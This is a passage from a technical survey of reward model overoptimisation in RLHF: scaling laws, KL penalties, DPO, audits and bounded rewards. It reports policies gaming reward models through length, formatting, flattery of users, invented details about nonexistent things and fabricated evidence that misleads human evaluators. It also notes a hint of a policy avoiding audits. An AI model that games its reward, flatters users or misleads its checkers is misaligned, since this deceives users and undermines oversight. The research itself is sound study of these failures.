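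The result on the KL penalty challenges standard practice the most. In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied only the penalty. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. A penalised run followed the same gold curve as an unpenalised one and settled partway along it, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked as well.

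Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes from one update to the next, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. The finding is still evidence against the idea that the penalty steers a policy towards better answers at the same distance.

### How much optimisation the data can support

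Gao and colleagues left open how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law for this, in which the attainable gain with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

They derive the law in a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The reference policy picks a relevant answer without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The optimised policy can use the M comparisons in any way at all, but it must stay within K nats of the reference policy. Its gain over μ is then at most

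σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof has two independent halves, one for each term in the minimum.

The half about the KL budget uses a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f be t times the chosen answer's reward above μ, for some positive number t. Under the reference policy the reward is a plain normal draw, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

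gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The inequality holds for every t, so we can choose the value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is t = √(2K)/σ. The bound then becomes σ√(2K).

The half about the data starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking an answer outside the data earns μ on average. The best a policy could do is find the highest-reward answer among those in the data that are relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Counting the option of falling back on an average answer, N is 1 + 2pM.

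With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, for example, the data cover about 6,000 relevant answers, and log 6,001 is 8.7. At a budget of 2 nats, the KL term is smaller than the data term, and the gain is at most 2σ. Above 8.7 nats, the data term is smaller, and the gain is at most 4.2σ however far the policy drifts. The bound levels off there and does not fall, because it describes the best possible use of the data. A policy that keeps maximising a flawed proxy can do worse than the bound, which is why Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like log(pM). Since p is a stylised quantity, a developer can use this result to decide how a budget should grow, but not what it should be.

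The bound is also nearly attainable. M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, so 300,000 comparisons can rank about 775. A policy can then choose the highest-ranked relevant answer. When both the data and the budget are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound, even when the labels are noisy.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies built from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired the answers to each prompt, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

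For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √log M line still fit well when about a third of the labels were flipped at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and when a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates π* replaced best-of-n.

Growth is clearly very slow, but its exact form is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as √log M. It fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two are hard to tell apart because they are almost linear functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment can't separate the effect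 of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

The practical message is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix overoptimisation by collecting more of the same data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.83 to 3.55, or by about 25%, for a hundred times the labelling cost. In the same step, the KL budget that the data can support grows by only ln 100, or 4.6 nats. (The 25% refers to the theoretical law. The fitted lines include an intercept, so the percentage change in measured gains can be different.)

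### The same curve without a reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, where β is once again the coefficient of the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

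The log Z term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. The remaining loss contains only the policy's own probabilities, and a developer can minimise it directly on the comparison data. The policy then acts as its own reward model, with β · log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models often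 did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula is right.

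Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the comparison data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons of those two, with one label in favour of each. Any policy that makes the first two equally probable then minimises the DPO loss, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In standard RLHF, a reward model has to overrate unfamiliar answers before the policy moves to them, but DPO can shift probability to them without that step. The implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons also gives little warning, since it showed little or no relationship with the win rate among models of the same size.

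### What a gold model leaves out

Most of these results measure quality with a model rather than with people. The main limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gold model can reveal a gap between the proxy and the labels but not between the labels and what people actually want. If labellers prefer answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also score those answers highly, and its score will keep rising as the policy learns to produce them.

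The gold and proxy models may also share errors, because in this experiment both were GPT-3 models and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Shared errors don't show up as a difference between the two models' scores, so the measured peak probably comes after the point where people would notice a decline.

One prompt from the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the choice was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). At n = 30,000, it was an answer that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The pothole answer's gold score was higher than the correct answer's, which shows that the gold score is itself a proxy for answer quality. Individual prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of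 them.

Another difference is that people disagree with one another and with themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, compared reward models trained on human and simulated labels. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell under strong optimisation. The same happened with simulated labels from 13 varied annotators with added random noise. With labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than it did with human labels. A developer relying on that annotator would have concluded that far more optimisation was safe. Yet a single GPT-4 prompt could agree with the human majority slightly more often than the varied annotators did, so agreement with people is not enough to make a simulated annotator a good substitute for human ones.

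Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so label noise can't be the whole explanation. Noise probably makes the reward model worse, so that quality peaks after less optimisation. If so, experiments with a consistent gold model overestimate how much optimisation is safe with human labels.

Choi and colleagues tested their formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They reweighted existing texts to favour those with high proxy scores, without training a policy. The proxy was either one rater's scores or an automatic judge's, and other ratings served as the true reward. Constants estimated from 30% of the texts predicted the gains on the rest well. But the test only went up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling reaches about 0.19. The human data therefore supports the early part of the curve but doesn't cover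 the part where quality falls.

### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

A KL divergence that was safe for one method can't be used as a limit for another, because methods differ greatly in how far they optimise the reward per nat. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach peak quality and to go past it. A KL divergence at which PPO is still improving can therefore be well past the peak for best-of-n.

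KL divergence counts every change in the policy's probabilities, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose the reference policy opens half of its answers with "Certainly", and a trained policy does so every time. This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. Ten such habits, independent of one another, add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 sampling does, though the answers may be no better or worse. A change that matters a great deal can also barely raise the average KL divergence, as when a policy starts giving a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand.

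Best-of-n avoids most of this wasted KL because it only selects among the reference policy's answers by their score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, best-of-n's output comes close to that of the ideal KL-constrained policy. PPO's extra KL therefore probably comes from how it trains, not from the objective. Each update starts from the previous one's policy, so incidental changes can accumulate.

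Even the best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is not always exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) and Mroueh treat it as an upper bound on the divergence. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each with 50% probability, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The difference should matter most for prompts with few plausible answers.

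The problem also arises between methods that share a loss function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies with the IPO loss both offline, on a fixed set of answers, and online, on answers that the current policy generated and a preference model judged. On all four datasets, the performance of both versions rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, but online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. Broader coverage and better answers in the offline data did not convincingly explain the gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesises that the penalty works poorly when all the training answers come from another policy.

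Choi and colleagues measured a similar shortfall for DPO. At the same KL divergence, a DPO-trained policy achieved only about half the gain of the ideal reweighting of the same answers, as measured by a separate reward model.

The proxy score is a better measure of how hard a method has optimised a given reward model. In the OpenAI experiment, the gold scores of PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. PPO at first needs a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it then reaches a higher gold score.

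## What do language models learn to do to please a reward model?

The exploits that researchers have measured are mostly features common in good answers, such as length, clear formatting, agreement, confidence and signs of care. A reward model that has learned to score these features highly does so even when an answer lacks the quality they usually accompany. Different reward models overrate different features, so the policies trained on them learn different exploits.

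### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train policies on three kinds of data: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange, and dialogue. Answers got longer in all three, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 98% of the gain came from writing more. Length explained less of the gain in dialogue (about 73%) and in technical answers (about 47%), which were already close to the length limit.

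They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

This reward is highest when the answer has exactly the target length L, which Singhal and colleagues set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. On dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Even if the annotators favour long answers, that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave longer text than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of WebGPT comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from repeating itself to reach the target length, so it learned to be more descriptive instead.

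Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. For each of a set of school maths problems, they generated a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to almost 500 words. Padding the correct answer made the oldest model more likely to score it above the wrong one, but made several newer models more likely to score the wrong answer higher. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

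Formatting is also easy to add. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained bold text, lists, emojis or links and made copies without them. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.75%. Three of the six open preference models they tested chose bold text at least 97% of the time. In votes by real users, winning answers also had more bold text and lists than losing ones, but the difference was usually smaller than in GPT-4's choices.

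Very little data can bias a reward model toward formatting. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 comparisons with no formatted answers and added about 500 in which the answer with a list won. The resulting reward model chose lists in 77.5% of test pairs, up from 51%. The researchers also trained policies on reward models with similar biases. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers both produced more formatting than a single round of DPO that used the same number of reward-model scores.

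### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that optimising answers against the reward model used in Claude 2's training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two forms increased: praising a text more when the user says they like it, and repeating a user's mistake.

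Mixed results make sense, because optimisation increases sycophancy only under certain conditions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive these conditions in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) from the formula for the best policy π*. On a prompt where the user is wrong, optimisation makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the reference policy's answers that agree with the user than among those that don't. With a strong KL penalty, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two groups, but with a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to increase agreement.

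Suppose the reference policy agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time, and every correction scores 0.8. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0.5 and 10% score 1.2, so their average is 0.57. Agreement falls to 26% at β = 1 but rises to 70% at β = 0.1. A developer who compared average scores would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy, but that is true only when optimisation is weak.

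Current reward models sometimes score agreement with the user above correctness. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five reward models they tested then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only weak support, in three datasets of human comparisons, for the common explanation that reward models favor agreement because they learn from the choices of people who like it. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community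 Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

The datasets differ most where agreeing with the user does harm. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even if agreement is rewarded because users are mostly right, the data could still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward.

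Automated judges can also add bias. In another experiment, the same researchers trained 3-billion-parameter policies on scores from a language model that followed a rubric. Some rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, while others played them down. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and decreased it in others.

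### Invented detail and displays of diligence

Reward models also tend to favour confident answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking those answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five reward models also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged one more often than not. Policies can learn to exploit this preference. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but also more overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

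Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that two equally accurate reward models can teach opposite exploits. They built a policy and a proxy reward model from each of two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, and trained each policy against each reward model. Both proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons, and each predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. The gold score was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

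The study borrows the word "rent" from economics, where it can mean income that someone obtains without creating anything of value. Here, an answer's rent is its proxy score minus its gold score, with both measured in standard deviations. The share of the proxy gain that quality does not back is the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

If the proxy score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, and an index above 1 means quality fell.

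After 600 steps, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies, so rent made up between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 by the end. The gold score mostly levelled off rather than falling, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

To find the source of the rent, the researchers removed one behaviour at a time from the answers and rescored them. Removing the formatting eliminated 35% of the rent when a Qwen policy was trained on the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% when the reward model was Llama. Lists of external resources accounted for about 5% of the rent under the Llama reward model. Length accounted for 14% to 30%, although this estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting. Formatting, resource lists and length together explained at most about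 half of the rent.

Some of the remaining exploits concern the content of the answers. Wang, Du and colleagues gave the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 questions on nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies. One question was about the key provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer would be that the model can't verify that the act exists.

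| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (supervised only) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (supervised only) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

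Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model scored confident, specific answers above answers that admitted uncertainty, and policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The Llama reward model gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent. Policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how the user could look up the answer.

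The supervised models already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so training on the Qwen reward model only strengthened an existing tendency. Training on the Llama reward model changed behaviour much more, and the policies almost stopped answering. As a result, a developer who tested only for invented details would have seen a great improvement.

Sycophancy did not increase under either reward model. Answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion got about the same proxy score as other answers, although their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The condition derived by Shapira and colleagues explains this result, because agreeing with the user gave no clear advantage in proxy score and so left optimisation little to amplify.

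A reward model from the same family as the policy scored the policy's answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher from the start, but optimisation didn't widen the gap. The amount of comparison data mattered much more. With best-of-64 sampling, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

The policies in this study had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger models store more facts. But one of the exploits, adding formatting, also appears in larger public models. In Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, the share of answers with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat during the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

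### Occasional checks against the gold score

Wang, Du and colleagues also tested whether occasional audits during training would reduce rent. Using the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model, they audited each answer with probability p. Unaudited answers kept their proxy score, while audited answers got their gold score minus a fine of F for every unit of rent above a tolerance. Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.8, so its rent is 1.2. With a tolerance of 0.7 and F = 5, an audit cuts its reward from 2.0 to 0.8 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.7.

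They kept p × F at 1, so the expected fine was the same whether audits were rare with large fines or frequent with small ones. Because the audits brought the gold score into training, it was no longer an independent measure of quality. Two separate language models therefore compared each policy's answers with the supervised model's.

| Audits | Share of answers audited | Win rate against supervised model | Capture index |
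|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the audit probability p (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). One likely reason is that a rare, huge fine lets a few answers dominate a training update. Frequent audits also bring more of the gold score into training, but that probably wasn't the main reason, because auditing 5% of answers without a fine raised the win rate only to 68.0%.

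Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama reward model did. They gave the best result of any partial audit, but no more improvement per audit than random audits. The two reward models' scores diverged further as the policy changed, which raised the share of audited answers from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which could mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from a run with random audits was within the margin of error.

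Two common remedies did worse than no remedy. The win rate was 60.4% with a length penalty and 61.4% with the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward. Audits did better, but they require judgements more reliable than the reward model's. Here the gold score was more reliable by definition. A developer would have to rely on people or a stronger model, and any errors they made would also affect the training.

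### Answers that persuade people without being correct

A policy may learn to convince the people who check its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and to argue for its choice. They used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. Training raised the share of answers they judged right by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed the model's accuracy. When the model was wrong, evaluators accepted its answer 70.2% of the time after training, up from 46.7% before.

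The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming, where the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each task. Evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs after training, compared with 29.6% before. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and even wrong ones could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote.

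The setup has serious problems, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the texts, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was given none of the text. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive.

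Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the full texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three original settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone didn't cause the original decline.

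The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about standard RLHF, but better evidence about what can happen when a reward model can't check an answer. Reward models can also have this problem outside flawed experiments, for example when a task is too difficult for the people who supply the comparisons.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts of two reward problems that reached users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

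OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users may also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

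The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the user trial couldn't replace one because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial.

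The second case began with ChatGPT's harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which partly explains the habit.

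Training explained more of the habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with either word higher than answers to the same tasks without them. OpenAI did not say in its post how it computed that reward, which could have come from a learned reward model, a language model with a rubric, or something else. The case is therefore good evidence that a mistaken reward signal can create a habit, but not necessarily evidence about learned reward models.

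During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion even though the reward applied only to answers with the instructions. It probably spread further because some of the model's answers containing creature words were reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and models trained on those examples used the words more readily. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, including some that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

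OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid these words in Codex, its coding agent.

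## How well does it work to hold the policy back?

A developer who can't correct a reward model can still limit how hard the policy optimises it, which can prevent the collapse in quality that unlimited optimisation causes. In most experiments, however, the limit only keeps the policy near a peak in quality that it would have reached and passed without the limit. Finding that peak requires some measurement of the true reward.

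### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), guards against errors on answers unlike those in the comparison data.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the effect of a KL penalty with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it to 16.81. The penalty therefore prevented a loss of about 7 points and allowed a gain of less than half a point. The researchers chose the best coefficient using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

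Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported the same pattern in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. When they raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the policy's answers won more comparisons.

Early stopping guards against the same errors. The developer saves copies of the policy during training, evaluates them with something other than the reward model, and keeps the best. Gao and colleagues found that penalised and unpenalised runs follow the same curve of quality against KL divergence, so the two methods differ mainly in how much work they take. Tuning a penalty takes several training runs, while early stopping takes only one but requires the developer to evaluate many copies. The developer may also miss the best copy if quality falls quickly.

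### When a few errors are enormous

The KL penalty depends on how much more probable an answer has become, but not on how wrong its score is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the reference policy gives answers with errors above t with probability t⁻², for every t above 1. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A new policy raises the total probability of these answers to 0.1% and scales down all the others slightly. Even if each of these errors were only just above a million, the average proxy reward would rise by about 1,000. (With these tails, it rises by about 2,000.) The KL divergence is

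0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.020 nats

A simpler upper bound on the KL divergence is 0.001 · log(10¹²), or 0.028 nats. The actual divergence is about a tenth of that from best-of-2 sampling. True quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the answers still come from practically the same distribution as before.

A policy can do even better by this measure if it moves only 0.001% of its probability to errors above one billion. This raises the proxy reward by at least 10,000 with a KL divergence of less than 0.0005 nats. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, however large β is, and the sum Z in the formula for the best policy π* is infinite. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead, a divergence of 0.020 nats could raise the average error by at most √(2 · 0.020), or 0.2 standard deviations.

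This proves that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Training could reach answers this rare only through gradual drift, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. In the example above, the policy gained over 1,000 points with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats.

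This is fairly good evidence that neither model has errors of the catastrophic kind, although no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. But light tails alone don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty keeps raising true quality if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. They think real errors are not independent of quality, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

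A variation on one of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers between −1 and 1 in quality it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the average quality is 0.74 for answers that score above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.34 for those above 3, because most of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

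### Bounding the reward

The heavy-tail argument fails if each answer's score has a ceiling. If every score lies between 0 and 1, for example, moving 0.1% of the probability can raise the average by at most 0.001. A ceiling on only the average would not help, because a few enormous scores could still bring the average up to it.

Fu and colleagues bound the reward with a sigmoid:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

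Here r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of a reference policy's answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward is the probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference answer. It is 0.73 if the policy's answer scores 1 point higher, 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher and 0.998 if it scores 6 points higher. The policy therefore gains a lot from becoming clearly better than the reference policy, but almost nothing from raising an already high score. Fu and colleagues expect more hacking at such high scores.

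The experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and compared several ways of changing the reward. A language model judged the trained policies' answers against those of the supervised model, with a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.10% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its mean | 0.00% |
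| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference answers | 70.81% |

The contrast is large partly because the unchanged score did so badly. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, and a policy that loses 99.9% of comparisons has collapsed. The rescaled score did nearly as well as the sigmoid, so the sigmoid's exact shape may not matter much. Limiting the score is not enough by itself, since clipping failed completely.

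Some of the benefit probably comes from more stable training. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, which is harder when rewards are very large. In runs with two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged reward led first to hacking and then to a collapse of the proxy reward. Successful hacking would keep the proxy reward high, so the collapse suggests that training was unstable. The sigmoid also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse without it.

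Bounding the reward with a sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so an overrated answer with the highest score still gets the highest reward. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the KL-penalised policy ends up choosing the worst answer even though every score lies between 0.6 and 1.2. A bound can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward includes rare, huge gains and losses. Clipping the reward removes the agent's incentive to account for them.

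### Penalising rare answers more heavily

The χ² penalty (pronounced "chi-squared") replaces the logarithm in the KL divergence with the probability ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

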